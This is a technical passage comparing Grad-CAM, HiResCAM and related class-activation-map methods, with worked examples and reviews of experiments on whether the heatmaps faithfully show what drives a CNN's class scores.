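Under global average pooling, all activations in a feature map have the same local derivative, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging. Some classifiers have no such pooling. Their head is a fully connected layer attached directly to the feature maps, with a separate weight for every activation:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{k,c} A_{ij}^k$$

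The local derivative with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is now $w_{ij}^{k,c}$, which can differ from position to position. For 512 feature maps of size 7 by 7, this head has 25,088 weights per class, compared with 512 for a pooled head. The extra weights allow the same pattern to affect the class score differently depending on where it appears. A blue patch near the top of a photograph may be sky and count towards "airplane", while one near the bottom may be water and count against it.

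Grad-CAM still gives each map a single gradient weight. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) point out that multiplying a map by one number can brighten it, dim it or reverse all its signs, but can't make the same filter count for the class in one place and against it in another.

### Cancellation within one map

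Suppose a feature map $P$ has these activations and local derivatives:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial P}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The derivatives average +1, so Grad-CAM assigns 6 to the top left and 1 to the bottom right, as if both locations supported the class. Their true contributions are −6 and −1, so the feature map lowers the class score by 7 rather than raising it by 7, as Grad-CAM implies.

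The positive average comes entirely from the two positions where the filter's activation is zero. A higher activation there would have raised the score, but zero activations contribute nothing to it. Discarding negative derivatives, as Grad-CAM+ does, would worsen the problem by increasing the gradient weight to 1.5.

A second feature map, $Q$, has one active position:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Q}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

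Here the average gradient is 0, so $Q$ vanishes from the heatmap, although its activation of 3 adds 15 to the score. This zero is wrong because the −5 that cancels the 5 belongs to a position where the filter had no activation. In the three-map network, the zero at the top right was correct because the contributions of two maps cancelled.

The size of the error follows from the definition of covariance. Write $g_{ij}$ for the local derivatives of one map, $\alpha$ for their average and $Z$ for the number of positions:

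$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}A_{ij} = \alpha\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} + Z\,\mathrm{cov}(g,A)$$

The left-hand side is the map's true contribution, and the first term on the right is the total that Grad-CAM assigns to it. The covariance is positive if the filter tends to respond where its response raises the class score, and negative if it tends to respond where its response lowers the score. The last term is −14 for $P$ and +15 for $Q$. It is always zero under global average pooling because $g$ is constant.

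If $P$ and $Q$ are the only two maps in a network without a bias, the class score is 8:

| Position | From $P$ | From $Q$ | True total | Grad-CAM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Grad-CAM correctly makes the top left the brightest location, but for the wrong reason. Its value of 6 there comes from $P$, which lowers the score at that location, and it leaves out $Q$, which raises it. Grad-CAM also shows the bottom right as slightly raising the score, when it slightly lowers it.

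### HiResCAM and its guarantee

The method that Draelos and Carin propose, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own local derivative and only then adds up the maps:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

This takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, since both methods need the same derivatives. ReLU, rescaling and enlargement follow as usual.

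The proof that HiResCAM reproduces the class score is short. If the head is one fully connected layer, the local derivative is the layer's weight, so

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_{ij}^{k,c}A_{ij}^k, \qquad \sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^c = y^c - b^c$$

The network adds up the products in $H_{ij}^c$ to compute the score. Because the head is linear, setting every activation at a position to zero changes the score by exactly $-H_{ij}^c$, so any position that is still bright after ReLU raised the score. Grad-CAM replaces $w_{ij}^{k,c}$ with an average that the network does not use to compute the score.

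HiResCAM prevents cancellation within a map but not between maps. At the top left of the example, its value is 9, which doesn't show that $P$ contributed −6. Like Grad-CAM, it also explains the raw class score, so making the same change to every class's weights can alter the heatmap.

The guarantee applies to positions in the last feature maps, whose grid is much coarser than the image's pixel grid. Each activation there depends on a large area of the image, but enlarging the grid places its contribution over only part of that area. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe maps of this family as enlarged attributions to an intermediate layer, not as complete divisions of the output among pixels.

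Draelos and Carin also limit the guarantee to heads with a single fully connected layer. VGG-16 has several, with ReLU between them, and in such a head the contributions may not add up to the class score. For example, if the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2A-4)$ and $A=3$, the score is 2 and the derivative is 2, so HiResCAM reports a contribution of $2 \times 3 = 6$. The contribution exceeds the score by 4 because it leaves out the bias of −4 inside the head. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) gives the general rule that, in a ReLU network, the products of activation and derivative add up to the class score if there are no biases, and otherwise the bias terms must be included in the sum.

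Even when the contributions add up to the score, each one may not equal the drop in score when its activation is set to zero. If the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1-A_2)$ with $A_1=3$ and $A_2=1$, the contributions of 3 and −1 add up to the score of 2. But setting $A_1$ to zero lowers the score by only 2, because ReLU stops it from going below zero.

Researchers also use HiResCAM outside these conditions. *On Thin Ice* (2025) applies it to Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to explain how the detector finds animals in aerial photographs. It uses HiResCAM for its finer spatial detail, because the animals are often small. That is a reasonable motive, but the proof does not cover this use because the detector has many layers between the chosen feature maps and the class score.

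### When the two methods agree

When a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM, because the derivative of the class score is the same at every location within a feature map. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks that end this way, so the two methods give identical heatmaps for many common classifiers.

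If the head begins with global average pooling, the score depends on a feature map only through its mean, whatever layers come next. Every activation affects that mean equally, so the score's derivative is the same at every location in the map. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, even if several nonlinear layers follow the pooling. With those layers, neither heatmap is guaranteed to reproduce the score, so a match between them is not evidence that they are faithful.

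Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. They deleted the pixels each heatmap ranked highest and measured how much the estimated time changed. On three convolutional networks with pooling, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.002 hours (about seven seconds). On a vision transformer, they differed by 0.359 hours (about 22 minutes). The transformer's derivatives vary from patch to patch because it predicts the time from a class token, a separate list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches.

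*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) also found nearly identical heatmaps, using MobileNetV2 on images made from malware files. It attributes this to the small size of the last feature maps, 7 by 7, and cites Draelos and Carin for the explanation. But Draelos and Carin's explanation is pooling, which MobileNetV2 normally has. Heatmaps can differ even on a small grid, as they do for the 2 by 2 maps $P$ and $Q$.

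Whether the two methods give the same result also depends on the chosen layer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* points out that a normalization layer and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. The methods coincide on the feature maps that enter the pooling, but they can differ on the convolution's output because the later ReLU gives some positions a derivative of zero.

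### The PASCAL VOC experiments

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. The methods would have produced identical heatmaps on ordinary versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so the researchers replaced the networks' pooling with an extra convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They trained the networks on labels for whole images and tested them on 1,449 photographs with known object outlines.

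For each class, they measured the Euclidean distance between the heatmap and the true contributions. They also measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the object, calculated as their shared area divided by their combined area. For each method, class and network, they used the brightness threshold that gave the best overlap. The table shows selected classes, with distances for Grad-CAM and overlaps for ResNet.

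| Class | Distance, DenseNet | Distance, ResNet | Overlap, Grad-CAM | Overlap, HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 | 29.4% | 30.9% |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 | 36.3% | 28.3% |

HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class in both networks. This result was guaranteed, because the reference for the true contributions is the same sum of products that HiResCAM computes. It therefore adds no experimental support to the proof. Grad-CAM's distances do show that real trained weights vary enough within a map to make averaging inaccurate. It is hard to judge how inaccurate, because Draelos and Carin give no baseline, such as the distance between two unrelated heatmaps.

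Over all classes, Grad-CAM overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM, at 29.4% against 28.9% on DenseNet and 31.8% against 29.1% on ResNet. The DenseNet difference is too small to mean much, and HiResCAM did better there on nine of the 20 classes. Overlap had little to do with distance from the true contributions. On ResNet, Grad-CAM was furthest from them for airplanes, where the overlaps were equal, and closest for sofas, where its advantage in overlap was largest.

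Draelos and Carin also asked people to compare the heatmaps. They picked 250 image-class pairs at random and showed the ResNet's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, for a total of 3,750 answers from 42 workers. They chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, as bigger for 16, and as more focused on the labelled object for 18. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM. Potted plants were an exception, with 40% for Grad-CAM and 45% for HiResCAM.

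The workers could see where the sofa was, but not which parts of the photograph had raised the score for "sofa", so their answers are good evidence about localization but can't be used to judge faithfulness.

### Why a less faithful map can fit the object better

A filter often responds to a whole object while the head uses the response in only one part of it. Suppose a cat fills the top half of a photograph, and one feature map has these activations and derivatives:

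$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

HiResCAM highlights only the top left cell, where the contribution is 8, and covers half the cat. Grad-CAM applies the average derivative of 0.5 to the whole map, gets 2 in both top cells and covers the cat perfectly, even though erasing the top right cell would leave the score unchanged. Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one real photograph and found that averaging expanded the highlighted area in the same way, by giving more weight to certain feature maps that happened to cover more of the object.

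In the opposite case, a network relies on something outside the object. If it recognizes trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap has to highlight the tracks and will overlap poorly with the train. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap should never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct. But once a method has been proven faithful, the overlap between its heatmaps and the objects can help in judging the network.

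They read the low overlaps on PASCAL VOC as a sign that the networks made some use of background and related objects. That may be right, but a network that used only birds' heads would also have low overlap, because a head is a small part of a bird. The coarse grid also limits the overlap. Separating these explanations would require adding up the contributions inside and outside each outline.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* also separates localization from explanation. It tests the difference by generating ResNet-18 heatmaps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The network ranked that class last. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing, whereas Grad-CAM++ and other methods that apply ReLU before adding the maps still highlighted the animals. Highlighting the most prominent objects is useful for drawing bounding boxes but does not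 explain the orchid's score.

The same paper gives the best argument for keeping the average. Derivatives in deep networks can be noisy, while activations retain the layout of the image more reliably, so averaging the derivatives may remove noise along with real differences between locations. The paper tested this on VGG-16 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM in both tests. When only the highlighted parts of each image remained, where a smaller drop is better, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. When the highlighted parts were removed, where a larger drop is better, it fell by 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with HiResCAM.

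Unlike overlap, these tests measure the network's response, so they are evidence about faithfulness. They don't contradict the proof, because VGG-16 has several fully connected layers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were also slightly larger, which is an advantage in both tests. Still, HiResCAM isn't necessarily the more faithful method for a head like VGG-16's.

### Lung findings that seem to come from the heart

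The disagreement has practical consequences in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021). The paper's network, AxialNet, applies the same convolutional layers and the same fully connected layer to every slice, or cross-section, of a chest CT scan, then averages the slices' scores for each of 80 abnormalities. Averaging divides each weight by the number of slices but leaves the score linear in the last feature maps, so HiResCAM's guarantee still holds. Each abnormality has its own sigmoid output, so its raw score is the right quantity to explain.

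In the published examples of three lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall. The findings were groundglass (hazy grey areas in the lung), opacity, and aspiration (food or fluid in the airways). HiResCAM gives the exact contributions for this head, so Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed the wrong regions for what the network had used. The two methods' heatmaps looked similar for honeycombing, interstitial lung disease, and atherosclerosis of the great vessels.

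Draelos and Carin suspect that some filters respond to light grey tissue. Light grey is abnormal in the lung, which is mostly black on a CT scan, but normal in the heart. The fully connected layer can give such a filter positive weights at lung positions and weights near or below zero where the heart usually lies. Grad-CAM averages these into one positive weight for the whole map, so the heart, where the filter responds most strongly, becomes the brightest part of the heatmap. This is the same error as in map $P$, where the highest activation had a negative derivative. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by inspecting the filters.

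They did measure how much of the highlighted area lay in organs where each abnormality can occur. They compared AxialNet after ordinary training with a version whose training penalized positive contributions from other organs:

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| With the penalty | 21.4% | 27.6% |

The penalty used HiResCAM's values, so HiResCAM's score was expected to improve. But those values are the actual contributions to the class score, so the network did rely more on the right organs. Grad-CAM's maps showed little of this change. Even with the penalty, almost three quarters of the area HiResCAM highlighted was outside the permitted organs, so the examples with neatly highlighted lungs are probably better than average.

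A faithful heatmap can be more useful than an unfaithful one even if it highlights the wrong place. For an overweight patient, the network without the penalty correctly gave a high probability of atherosclerosis in the great vessels, 170% above average. HiResCAM highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the vessel. Body fat is a risk factor for atherosclerosis but not a sign of it on a scan. In a thinner patient with obvious calcium deposits in the vessel, the same network's output was only 108% above average. The network trained with the penalty focused more on the vessel, and its output for that patient was 157% above average.

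## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

The errors in the CT heatmaps came from a head that used the same filter's response differently in different places. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied an extreme case of this by building a classifier whose output cannot depend on the bottom of the image. Any brightness in that part of a heatmap must therefore be an error.

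Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a variant of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 activations. No pooling follows that layer, so the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every activation. They fixed the weights for the lowest nine of the 14 rows at zero and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet as usual.

The unused rows make up 64% of each feature map, but a smaller share of the image is unseen, because each activation depends on more of the image than its own cell covers. Activations in the fifth row, the lowest that the head uses, depend on pixels as far down as row 170 of 224. Only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no effect on the class scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone.

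The network still classified photographs well. The correct class was among its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its first choice was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think accuracy fell only slightly because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

### Why the unseen part lights up

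The mask comes after the convolutional layers, so their filters still process the whole image. A filter that detects fur responds to it at the bottom of the photograph as well as at the top. But the activations in the lowest nine rows have weights of zero, so changing them doesn't affect any class score, and their local derivatives are zero.

Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all 196 positions, including the 126 where they are zero. If $\bar g_k$ is the average derivative of map $k$ over the 70 positions that the head uses, the gradient weight is

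$$\alpha_k = \frac{70\,\bar g_k + 126\cdot 0}{196} \approx 0.36\,\bar g_k$$

The zeros shrink every map's weight by the same factor, which disappears when the program rescales the heatmap. Grad-CAM then multiplies the whole map by $\alpha_k$, including the nine rows that the head does not use. This produces the heatmap of a network that applies the average derivative from the top five rows at every position.

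An unused position can even become the brightest in the heatmap. Suppose the head uses only the top row of a 2 by 2 map, and the activations and derivatives are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left supplies the whole contribution of 8 to the class score, and the bottom left contributes nothing. The gradient weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the top left a value of 2 and the bottom left a value of 6. After rescaling, the bottom left has full brightness and the top left has a third of it.

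### Brightness in the dead zone

To measure the error, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

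They drew heatmaps for the class that the network predicted and calculated

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the enlarged heatmap and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of its squared values. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100.

| Method | What sets the weight of a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
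|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score after deleting the map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | First principal component of the maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate derivative at each position | 0 | 0 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the heatmap's squared brightness is in the dead zone, not that 22.7% of its total brightness is there. An even heatmap would score about 49, the square root of the dead zone's share of the image. Grad-CAM puts much less brightness there than an even heatmap would, but the correct amount is zero. Its scores also varied widely between images, with a spread of 13.4 points around the average on STACK-MIX.

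Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use derivatives, yet they score almost the same as Grad-CAM because all three methods give each map a single weight. Ablation-CAM directly measures the effect of deleting a map. In this network, that effect comes entirely from the top five rows, but the method still applies the resulting weight to all 14.

Grad-CAM++ probably scores higher than Grad-CAM because it discards negative derivatives, so its weighted maps cannot cancel one another in the dead zone. EigenCAM does not use the class score, and its heatmaps were more intense in the dead zone than a uniform heatmap would be.

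The test images make this error likely, because filters that support the prediction by responding to the upper animal will usually respond to the lower one too. A strip of grass or floor might activate them much less, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues report no averages for ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that the error occurs in a trained network, but not how large it typically is.

HiResCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each unused activation by its own derivative, which is zero. But its heatmap is also blank over parts of the image that the network can see. All nine unused rows are dark, and after enlargement the heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 downwards. This blank area covers 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image is unseen by the network.

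The wrongly blank band, from row 89 to row 170, covers more than a third of the image, including its centre, where ImageNet objects usually are. Pixels there can affect the class score through activations in higher rows of the feature maps. The zeros are still correct for positions in those maps, and HiResCAM's guarantee covers only those positions.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can highlight unseen regions before training. Their theorem concerns a simpler network for greyscale images, with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. Max pooling keeps only the highest activation in each small block. The linear layer has a separate weight for each remaining activation, and the weights for the lower half are zero. All other weights and the filter values are independent draws from a normal distribution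 with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

If $V$ is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM value at any position has a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

$L_{ij}$ is the value after ReLU but before rescaling, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random draws. The feature maps are $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after. Here $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The average heatmap is therefore positive wherever the image is not completely black, even in the half that the network cannot see.

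The proof depends on the final ReLU. Each gradient weight is an average of random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. With the filters held fixed, the weighted sum of the maps at one position, $S$, therefore has a normal distribution centred on zero. Let $s$ be its standard deviation. Before ReLU, the positive and negative values balance, but afterwards only the positive half remains:

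$$\mathbb{E}[S]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(S)] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s$$

For example, a total that is 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an average of 0 before ReLU and 1.5 after it. The rest of the proof finds a lower bound for $s$, which grows with the activations at that position. The number 20 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a general but loose bound on how far a random quantity can be from its mean. The average is in fact positive for any number of filters, as long as the patch is not black.

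Although the average brightness is positive, a position where at least one filter responds has an even chance of being dark in a single random network. The same formula applies to the half of the image that the network sees. The average is exactly proportional to $\lVert m\rVert_2$, so identical patches have the same expected brightness wherever they lie, and a white wall has a higher expected brightness than a black cat. The theorem thus shows that Grad-CAM does not distinguish the seen half from the unseen half in such a network, not that it favours the latter.

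Training breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on. Once a network has learned positive weights for filters that respond to a class, the weighted sum tends to be positive on an animal of that class. It may be consistently negative on a rival species, and ReLU would then set the dead zone to zero. The brightness in STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN is therefore probably due more to the second animal than to the chance effect in the theorem.

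Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training, but they do not show that their VGG-16 does. The evidence about trained networks comes from the experiment.

They also defend the theorem's single linear layer on the grounds that this design has been dominant since ResNet. They are right about the number of layers, but ResNet applies global average pooling before its linear layer, so that layer cannot ignore only the lower half of a map.

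### Other tests with known evidence

Training with a mask may produce an unusual network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) instead used networks with ordinary ImageNet training, including VGG19 and ResNet-152, and changed only the connections between the last feature maps and the class scores. Its DiFull test arranged four photographs in a square, ran the convolutional layers on each one separately and computed the class score from only one of them.

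The photographs at the top left and bottom right showed the same class. When only the top left could affect the score, Grad-CAM highlighted both. Like Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Rao and colleagues explain that averaging the derivatives over the whole grid makes the two photographs indistinguishable. Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate derivative for each position, did not have this problem.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is an artificial setting. They found similar results in DiPart, a more natural version in which some information from neighbouring photographs can reach the score. If the network processes the whole square and pools it in the usual way, all four photographs can affect the score. Highlighting a second dog may then be correct, because that dog may raise the score for the first dog's breed.

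Grad-CAM can also pass a test of this kind. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of certain colours and chose the most common colour. Grad-CAM passed the test for positive evidence. It found most of the pixels that raised the class score, although enlarging the heatmap blurred their edges. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on negative evidence because its heatmaps show none.

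The task's design probably helped. Every pixel of the right colour adds the same amount to the score wherever it is, so giving each feature map one weight loses little. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

They set the weights by hand because designing the images does not determine which parts of them a network uses. They trained one network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that left out the centre would have been faithful to that network, but it would have been counted as wrong when compared with the designed answer.

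The same doubt applies to the test in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). The networks in that test reached about 99% accuracy on images of geometric shapes against backgrounds that gave no clue to the class, so they must have used the shapes. But a few corners might have been enough to recognize a square, and the test treats the whole shape as the correct answer.

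A planted clue is easier to check. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to rely on a 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% with the marker and 63.0% without it, so the marker mattered. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the marker's area on every marked image, but also on 92% of unmarked images. The textbook takes this as a sign that the network still relied on the corner, which is plausible because the marker's absence can also be a clue. But a user who saw only the heatmap could not tell whether the marker was there.

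It is also possible to know which part of an image a network depends on when the training is ordinary and the images are unaltered. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict measurements of a single brain region from scans. When they removed that region from the scans, predictive accuracy fell almost to zero, confirming that the networks depended on it. Grad-CAM often failed to highlight the region. The networks were three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50. If they kept ResNet's usual pooling, averaging the derivatives can't have caused these failures.

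### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reported in *Feature salience* (February 2026) that heatmaps depend more on how conspicuous something is than on how much information it gives the network about the class. They tested five methods that assign importance to individual pixels: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They did not test Grad-CAM.

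Clark and colleagues trained networks on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not. In the third, no training image had a watermark. They then ran every network on the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

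Under all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2% or 3% of the variation in a comparison of the first two conditions.

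The networks did learn different things, but the heatmaps would have been a poor guide to which ones had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability of ranking a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. For networks trained with the watermark as a clue, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with an uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 either way.

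This result is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a watermark can affect a network's output even if it was never a clue in training. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so some of the importance assigned to the watermark may have been correct. Clark and colleagues also point out that networks trained with an uninformative watermark may use its pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath. Neither explanation applies to the masked VGG-16, because nothing in its dead zone can affect the output.

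Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The watermark looked the same but now had low values. For networks trained with watermarks, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, instead of more. Grad-CAM's average brightness would reverse similarly in the untrained network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem, because it is proportional to the size of the pixel values.

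Trained filters may not behave like random ones, so the watermark study can't show whether Grad-CAM has the same weakness. The study's networks would be suitable for testing this because they have fully connected heads without global average pooling. A strong response to the watermark could therefore spread through the heatmap even where the head makes little use of it.

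## What happens when a feature map is removed

Saying that a region supports "tiger cat" usually means that the "tiger cat" score would be lower without it. Grad-CAM does not test this. Its gradient weights are slopes of the score at the current activations, whereas removing a feature map sets all its activations to zero. The slopes predict the effect of removal in a linear head, where they stay constant, but they can change as the activations go to zero in a head with ReLU between its layers.

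Suppose a head averages a feature map and computes the class score from the mean, $x$, with two ReLU units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

The score rises until $x$ reaches 2 and then falls at the same rate. A few stripes might suggest a tiger cat, while many suggest a zebra. At $x=3$ the score is $3-2=1$ and the slope is $1-2=-1$, so Grad-CAM gives the map a negative weight and darkens the heatmap wherever the filter responded. But removing the map lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the map was supporting the class. The slope is still accurate for small changes, since a slightly weaker response would raise the score.

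The table adds two other heads, also at $x=3$. A gradient-based method estimates the map's contribution as the product of slope and activation.

| Class score | Slope | Slope × activation | Score now | Score without the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| $10-\mathrm{ReLU}(10-5x)$ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

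In the second row, the heatmap would be bright where the map lowers the score. In the third row, the score is saturated. It reaches its ceiling of 10 at $x=2$, so at $x=3$ a small change in $x$ has no effect and the gradient weight is zero, although the whole score depends on the map.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) criticizes derivatives for failures of this kind. They violate a property it calls sensitivity, which requires that a feature receive some credit if changing that feature alone from a baseline value changes the output. One remedy is to average the slope over the path from zero to the current activation. In the first row, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the path and −1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the activation, 3, gives 1, the true effect of removal. In the third row, the average is 10/3 and the product is 10.

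*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies this remedy to deep feature maps, with a separate average for each position. It also satisfies the dummy axiom, which Grad-CAM can violate and which requires a value of zero for any position that never affects the output. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) instead scales the input image up from a baseline and averages the Grad-CAM maps of the scaled copies. It still gives each feature map one weight, so it does not guarantee the exact totals in the example. When there are several feature maps, even the exact version shrinks them all together, so its values add up to the effect of removing all of them. The value for one map can differ from the effect of removing only that map.

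### Masking the image and deleting the map

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, report a case where Grad-CAM seemed to rank feature maps wrongly. They picked three maps at random, with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and used it as a mask, leaving visible only the area where the filter had responded. They ran the network on each masked image. The map with the highest weight, which had responded to a head, raised the target score least. Wang and colleagues call this "false confidence" and suspect that averaging the derivatives, or vanishing gradients, caused it.

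The experiment masks the image, which changes the input to every filter in the network. The new score therefore depends on how all the filters respond to what remains visible, and does not measure the effect of removing one feature map. The program also rescales each mask to run from 0 to 1, which makes a filter that barely responded as influential as one that responded strongly. A mask limited to a head leaves less of the picture visible than one that covers a body, and this alone could explain the low score.

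The comparison also wrongly assumes that a higher weight should mean a more important region. The head and body maps in Bae and colleagues' bird network showed that this isn't true even in a linear head. The counterexample is a good reason not to rank regions by weight alone, but it doesn't show that the weight of 0.035 was inaccurate for its feature map.

Score-CAM replaces the gradient weights with weights computed from the masked images. It takes the change in score for each mask, relative to a baseline image, and applies softmax to these changes so that the weights add up to one. If three masks changed the score by 2, 0 and −3, their weights would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Even the mask that lowered the score gets a positive weight, so Score-CAM, like Grad-CAM++, never subtracts a feature map.

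Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, measure removal directly. They set one feature map to zero inside the network, recompute the class score and base the map's weight on the difference. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, write the weight as

$$w_k^c = \frac{y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}}{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k}$$

where $y^c_{\setminus k}$ is the score without map $k$. The weight is negative if deleting the map raises the score. All three heads in the table would get the right sign, and the total that each map adds to the heatmap, before the final ReLU, would equal the fall in the score.

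According to Fu and colleagues, the denominator in the original method is roughly the class score, which is the same for every map. A map's high activations therefore count twice, once through the map's effect on the score and again when the program multiplies the map by its weight. In the three-map network, this would dim the bottom left of the cat heatmap from 0.25 to about 0.06. Ablation-CAM is also slow, because it runs the network once per feature map. Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.021 seconds for Grad-CAM.

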